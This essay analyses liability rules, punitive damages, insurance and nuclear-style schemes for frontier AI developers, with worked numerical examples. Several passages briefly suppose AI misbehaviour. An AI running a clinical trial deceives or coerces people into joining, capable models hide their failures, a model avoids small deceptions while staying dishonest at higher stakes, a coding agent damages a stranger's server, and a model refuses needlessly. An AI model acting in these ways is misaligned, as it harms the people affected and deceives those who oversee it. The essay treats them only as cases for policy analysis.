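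Staged release, in which a few trusted users get a model first, limits the activity level while the risks are still unclear. If a delay costs a developer 3 in lost sales but uncovers a flaw with an expected harm of 8, a strictly liable developer will accept the delay. A developer under a negligence rule will accept it if it thinks a court would expect it to. Courts may come to expect staged release for models that are good at hacking, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted early access to some of theirs.

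Spending on legal defence protects only the developer. Suppose an Italian developer that takes basic care can convince a court of it only half the time. Spending 2 on better records might raise that to nine times in ten, saving 6.4 in expected damages without preventing any accidents. The records can also help engineers, but the legal saving alone would justify the expense. Plain strict liability makes such records less valuable, since care is no defence, but it doesn't clearly make litigation cheaper overall. Shavell expects more claims under strict liability but a lower cost for each, because nobody has to argue about fault. He cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives.

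### Looking for dangers and reporting them

A developer that tests its model thoroughly can show a jury that it was careful. But if those tests reveal a danger, a victim's lawyers can use the results to prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a reason not to investigate risks too closely, and that the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators in those industries can demand tests and punish companies that hide the results. He says AI developers face no such regime, though he notes California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their protocols for some of the most serious risks.

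He thinks strict liability would solve only part of this. A victim would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but companies would still fear such evidence because it leads juries to award more. Evidence of causation would become more damaging, because once a victim had proved that the model caused the harm, the developer could not avoid liability by showing it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger about reporting dangers than about looking for them. In the example, a strictly liable developer that finds and fixes a flaw avoids the damages it would otherwise have paid, so private testing can be well worth the money, but the developer has little reason to publish the results. Under negligence, a developer has a reason to run the tests a court would expect, but running a test that nobody else performs may only hurt the developer.

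Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They think documenting safety work lowers a responsible developer's liability, and cite research on nuclear security, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good risk-management records can reduce a company's exposure and make insurance easier to get. They also blame the Fukushima disaster partly on a culture that overlooked inconvenient knowledge. The nuclear comparison is encouraging, but frontier developers have more freedom than nuclear operators to leave awkward questions uninvestigated. Nuclear operators are closely inspected, and a plant that kept no records would soon be in trouble with its regulator.

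Lawsuits can also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that negligence cases do this especially well because they examine how the defendant behaved. Customers can then avoid companies that turn out to be reckless. If they do, negligence restrains the activity level after all, through lower demand instead of damages. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls which found that private lawyers investigate defects and help to start recalls. Ramakrishnan also cites several studies which found that companies fear damage to their reputation more than the payments.

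For AI, the effect depends on cases getting far enough for the evidence to become public, and the parties settled *Garcia v Character Technologies* before trial. It also depends on customers caring about the harm. A parent may well drop a chatbot after reading that its maker cut safety testing short, but a business that likes a coding agent may not drop it because it once damaged a stranger's server. Negligence suits are therefore likely to discipline developers best when the victims resemble their customers.

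### Evidence from other industries

The results for car accidents are mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when some adopted no-fault insurance laws that limited drivers' liability. They estimated that the laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. In a RAND study, David Loughran found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Shavell notes that drivers have other reasons to be careful, since they may be hurt themselves or face prosecution. An AI company's staff are seldom hurt by its products, so liability could matter more to them.

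Medicine provides better evidence of wasted precautions. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent in states that had directly reduced doctors' liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier tests and treatments had apparently protected doctors more than patients, much as a model's unnecessary refusal protects its developer.

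But reducing liability to save money can cause harm. Using American birth records from 1989 to 2001, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that limits on damages for pain and suffering led to more complications in childbirth, while limits on joint liability led to fewer, probably because doctors could no longer rely on hospitals to pay for so much of the harm. Joint liability for AI may similarly make a deployer less careful if a rich developer can be made to pay for the harm.

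W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability costs at the average level raised American manufacturers' spending on research and development, relative to sales, by about 15 per cent. Very high liability costs reduced it. This suggests that moderate liability can lead companies to redesign their products instead of abandoning them. However, the study measured research spending in general, not spending on safety.

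The closest parallel to a general-purpose model is probably a raw material such as plastic. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in them, after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own innovation did not noticeably change. Congress limited suppliers' liability in 1998. Implants were a tiny market for DuPont, so leaving it cost the company little. A frontier developer earns much of its money from firms that build on its model, so it is unlikely to abandon them all, but it might well drop a small, risky group such as makers of medical devices.

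Direct evidence about AI companies is harder to interpret. About a week after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. That autumn, while several families were suing it, Character Technologies announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed, but both companies were also under pressure from the press and regulators. A firmer test would compare similar companies before and after a change in liability law. Vietnam's rule could eventually allow this comparison, but it is new and would mainly show how deployers respond.

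## Harm larger than the developer can pay

In the example of the $400 million accident, the developer could always pay. Suppose instead that it owns only $120 million. A court can still order it to pay $400 million, but the victims will collect only $120 million and the company will go bankrupt. A defendant that cannot pay the damages it owes is called judgment-proof. The $280 million that the victims cannot collect does not deter the developer.

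A strictly liable developer that takes no care now has a 10% chance of losing 120, an expected loss of 12. With basic care, it would spend 10 and still have a 4% chance of losing 120, for a total expected cost of 14.8. The developer therefore takes no care, although basic care would reduce expected harm by 24. Under negligence, the developer takes basic care because spending 10 frees it from liability, which is less than the expected loss of 12 from taking no care.

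*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why strict liability and negligence give companies different incentives to take care. Under strict liability, taking care only makes liability less likely, whereas under negligence it removes liability altogether. Negligence also fails to motivate care when a company has too little to lose. In the example, basic care is worth its cost to a company with assets above 100 under negligence, and above about 167 under strict liability.

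Limited assets also undo the main advantage of strict liability, its effect on the decision to release. A developer that could pay in full would cancel a release that earned 20 and cost society 26. A developer with assets of 120 releases the model without any care and expects to keep 8 (20 − 12), while society loses 20 (20 − 40). Under negligence, the same developer also releases the model but takes basic care, so society loses only 6 (20 − 26).

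### How far negligence helps

This result assumes that courts set the standard of care correctly and that victims can prove a breach, and it holds only by a thin margin. If victims could prove carelessness only four times in five, taking no care would cost the developer 9.6, which is less than the 10 that basic care costs, so it would take no care. If courts rejected basic care as inadequate half the time, taking it would cost 12.4 in total, and the developer would again take no care.

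*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds instead that strict liability leads to more care when care costs money and not just effort. Care can become more attractive partly because money spent on it is no longer there for victims to take. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that this makes care effectively cheaper, but notes that the effect is small when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the level of assets at which a strictly liable developer takes basic care from 167 to 160, so a developer with 120 still takes none.

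A $400 million accident would not bankrupt today's richest developers. Ramakrishnan reports that the leading AI companies and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. For them the problem starts with much larger disasters. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion:

| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) |
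|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 2,000 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, which costs it 60 including expected losses. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court required that programme, the developer would pay 50 to escape liability. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but it costs 200, and the developer expects to lose only 100 if it takes no precautions. No rule that puts only the company's existing assets at risk would make the comprehensive programme worth buying.

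Ramakrishnan also points out that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing offers some protection against bankruptcy. This difference may influence a large company more than the arithmetic does, though a large company can also reduce the assets it has at risk, for example by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets.

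### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Weil would have courts award them when a smaller accident suggests something far worse could have happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The developer could not have been confident that the system would misbehave only on this scale.

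In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates each victim's punitive award, S, as follows:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It equals 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

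Suppose the system had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, N is $1 billion. Suppose the trial also had a 10% chance of going wrong and causing $50 million of injuries, which makes CT $5 million. A patient with a typical injury worth $1 million would receive $200 million in punitive damages, and all the patients together would receive $10 billion. Since this would happen one time in ten, the developer's expected punitive payment is $1 billion, which matches the risk it imposed.

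But Weil is inconsistent about CT. He also describes it as the harm the system has actually done, which here is $50 million. The patients would then share $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of N. The larger award serves his purpose, but few companies could pay it, which is the problem the remedy was meant to solve. A one in a million chance of human extinction would cost $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. In 2024 Weil told Filan that insurance policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion.

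The formula depends on the same precautions reducing both risks. If the trial system had miscalculated a dose, fixing its arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so EP would be close to zero. Precautions against deception are more likely to reduce both risks, but a developer might remove the warning signs by training the system never to deceive trial patients, without making it any more honest when the stakes are higher.

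Weil's formula guards against this in part. Reducing the number of small injuries does not reduce the expected punitive damages, which still depend on N. But a developer that eliminates small injuries altogether never has to pay those damages. Weil conceded to Filan that he worries about this, and that other policies would have to address dangers that no smaller accident precedes. The problem is likely to be worst for the most capable models, which may be better at hiding their failures.

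Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates would vary so much that companies might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. Weil answers in the interview that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased overall. This reasoning holds only for awards a company can pay. If a jury is equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion against a company worth $10 billion, the average award is $10 billion but the average payment is $6 billion.

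Existing American law is another obstacle, because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable, but the patient in the example would receive punitive damages of 200 times that amount. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. Weil also suggests that legislation could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

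Civil-law countries would find the idea harder to adopt, since most limit damages to the victim's loss. France came closer in 2025, when it added a civil penalty to its Civil Code as Article 1254. A court may impose it on a business that deliberately committed a fault to obtain undue gains or savings and harmed several people in a similar situation. In the ordinary courts, the public prosecutor must request the penalty. The money goes to a fund for group actions, not to the victims. A company can be ordered to pay up to five times the profit it made.

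A developer that knowingly skipped a safety test to save money might face this penalty, but the penalty could not do what Weil wants. It applies only to deliberate wrongdoing and depends on profit, so a developer that honestly misjudged an enormous risk would owe nothing. If a court counted the 10 saved by skipping basic care as profit, it could impose at most 50. Russia has a less restrictive option, because Article 1064 of its Civil Code allows a statute to require payments beyond the harm done. Parliament would still have to write that statute and specify how courts should calculate payments for a disaster that did not happen.

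### Compulsory insurance

A developer with assets of 120 would not choose to insure fully. A fair premium for 400 of cover would be 16 even with basic care, but the developer expects to lose only 12 if it takes no care and buys no insurance. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A legislature therefore has to make the insurance compulsory, as the CIS model law would for high-risk AI.

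Suppose it does, and the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. It then charges a premium of 40 to a developer that takes no care and 16 to one that takes basic care. Basic care itself costs 10, so taking it reduces the developer's total cost from 40 to 26. The developer therefore takes basic care, and it cancels a release that would earn only 20, because that is less than 26. A strictly liable company that could pay in full would make the same choices.

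If the insurer cannot observe care, it must charge everybody the same, and the developer gains nothing from being careful. The insurer expects this and charges 40. A release that would earn 30 then doesn't happen, even though it would be worthwhile with basic care. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may work better in this case, because the company's own money stays at risk. In the example, requiring assets of 170 would make basic care worthwhile, but it would also shut out smaller developers whose models might do more good than harm.

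Insurance also helps when developers underestimate the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suspects that the most successful developers will be those that underestimate it most, because they will be the least cautious. An insurer bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk rather than the developer's, and the developer has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong.

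Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated performance tests, simulated attacks and continuous data on how customers use a model. Trout and his colleagues accept that past claims will be a poor guide, because the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Insurers have managed new technology before, for example by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Trout works for a company that insures and certifies AI agents, so he has an interest in a bigger market. The proposed tests would also reveal more about a finished agent than about what happened inside the developer's laboratory.

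### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from ordinary policies that didn't mention AI, so insurers were covering AI without having decided to. Businesses' spending on frontier AI had grown by more than 300% in 2025, so this unpriced exposure was growing too.

Many insurers responded by excluding AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators had approved over 80% of such exclusion forms.

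A few specialist firms were selling insurance designed for AI, covering losses from problems such as false answers and leaked data. The highest limits were $50 million, an eighth of the losses in the $400 million accident. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

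This risk is hard to insure because one fault can hurt thousands of policyholders at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on an established list of conditions for insurable risks, which include accidental losses, a limited maximum loss and a premium both sides can accept. A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses too large to meet the second condition. It would also start arguments over whether thousands of claims counted as one event. Insurers argued over whether the destruction of the World Trade Center's two towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

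Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. This makes sense for an insurer, but it would leave a gap under a law like Vietnam's, which makes the deployer pay first. A small clinic could owe damages for a fault in somebody else's model and have no insurance for them. Telling whether the model or the clinic's settings caused the loss would also require technical records that many firms don't keep.

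### Nuclear liability as a model

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The Act limits liability to that amount, and Congress has committed to deciding what further help to give if the damage exceeds it.

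American victims may sue a reactor's suppliers as well as its operator, but the operator's cover also pays for the suppliers' liability. For the most serious accidents, the defendants give up most of their defences, so victims need not prove fault. The international conventions channel liability to the operator more strictly. In much of western Europe, a supplementary convention adds public money to the Paris Convention's €700 million minimum, bringing the total to €1.5 billion. The Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997, sets a minimum of roughly $400 million, and states may fund part of it.

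Trout would apply this structure to frontier developers. They alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to carry insurance. A single defendant and a known maximum liability make the risk easier to insure. The drawback, as usual with channelled liability, is that deployers have less reason to take care.

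A liability cap affects care in the same way as a shortage of assets. If the law capped liability for the $400 million accident at $120 million, even the richest developer would take no care. With a cap of $200 million and insurance priced according to care, the developer takes basic care because it then pays $18 million instead of $20 million. This arrangement is better than unlimited liability for an uninsured company with assets of $120 million. But the developer still goes ahead with a release that earns $20 million, because it pays only $18 million of the $26 million that the release costs society.

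Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce activity without increasing care. He may be right about care, but less activity is an advantage when a release does society more harm than good. Private insurers could not provide that much cover anyway. Trout and colleagues estimate that even a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain them.

Inspection is the most encouraging part of the nuclear precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. After one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the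 chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

AI developers might be less willing than nuclear utilities to supervise each other. Utilities have little to lose by sharing safety methods, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their training methods. There are also far fewer AI developers, so a mutual fund would spread a loss less widely. If five developers had to provide the $16 billion that American reactor operators can raise, each would owe over $3 billion. A newcomer might be unable to pay that, even if the richest developers could.

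### The state as last insurer

The government often bears the loss above a liability cap or insurance limit. Japanese law set no limit on liability for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but it required only ¥120 billion in financial security for the plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the state had to finance the operator so that it could pay.

If developers expect such a rescue, they have less reason to insure or take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this "charity hazard" and gives two conditions for it in frontier AI. The catastrophe must be big enough to force an emergency response, and people must consider the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. The United States already has a formal arrangement for the government to share losses from terrorism. It began after insurers withdrew cover following the attacks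 of 11 September 2001, and the lack of cover halted large building projects and grounded airlines.

A government that will probably have to pay for harm beyond the developer's assets can at least charge the developer in advance. In the example, the government could cover the 280 of harm that exceeds those assets, for a fee of 28 if the developer takes no care and 11.2 if it takes basic care. The fee, the developer's own expected losses and any spending on care would then total 40 without care and 26 with basic care, which are the full costs to society.

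This works only if the fee depends on how much care the payer takes. Trout notes that American nuclear operators paid the government an indemnity fee based on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not reduce it. He proposes that AI developers pay a compulsory fee for every large training run. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. It would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. The government could leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, so that the developer would not be tempted to understate its own risk.

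Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. If the survey covered only how dangerous a model of a given size would be, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same fee, which is his criticism of the nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, which outside experts may know little about.

The government would spend the money on safety research that developers had also chosen to support, and would add more when many developers backed the same project. This would help pay for research that benefits competitors, which liability alone does little to encourage. The fee could apply even to a risk of human extinction, though Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay compensation for that. The fee would then be a tax on risk, set by expert estimates that could not be corrected using past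 losses.
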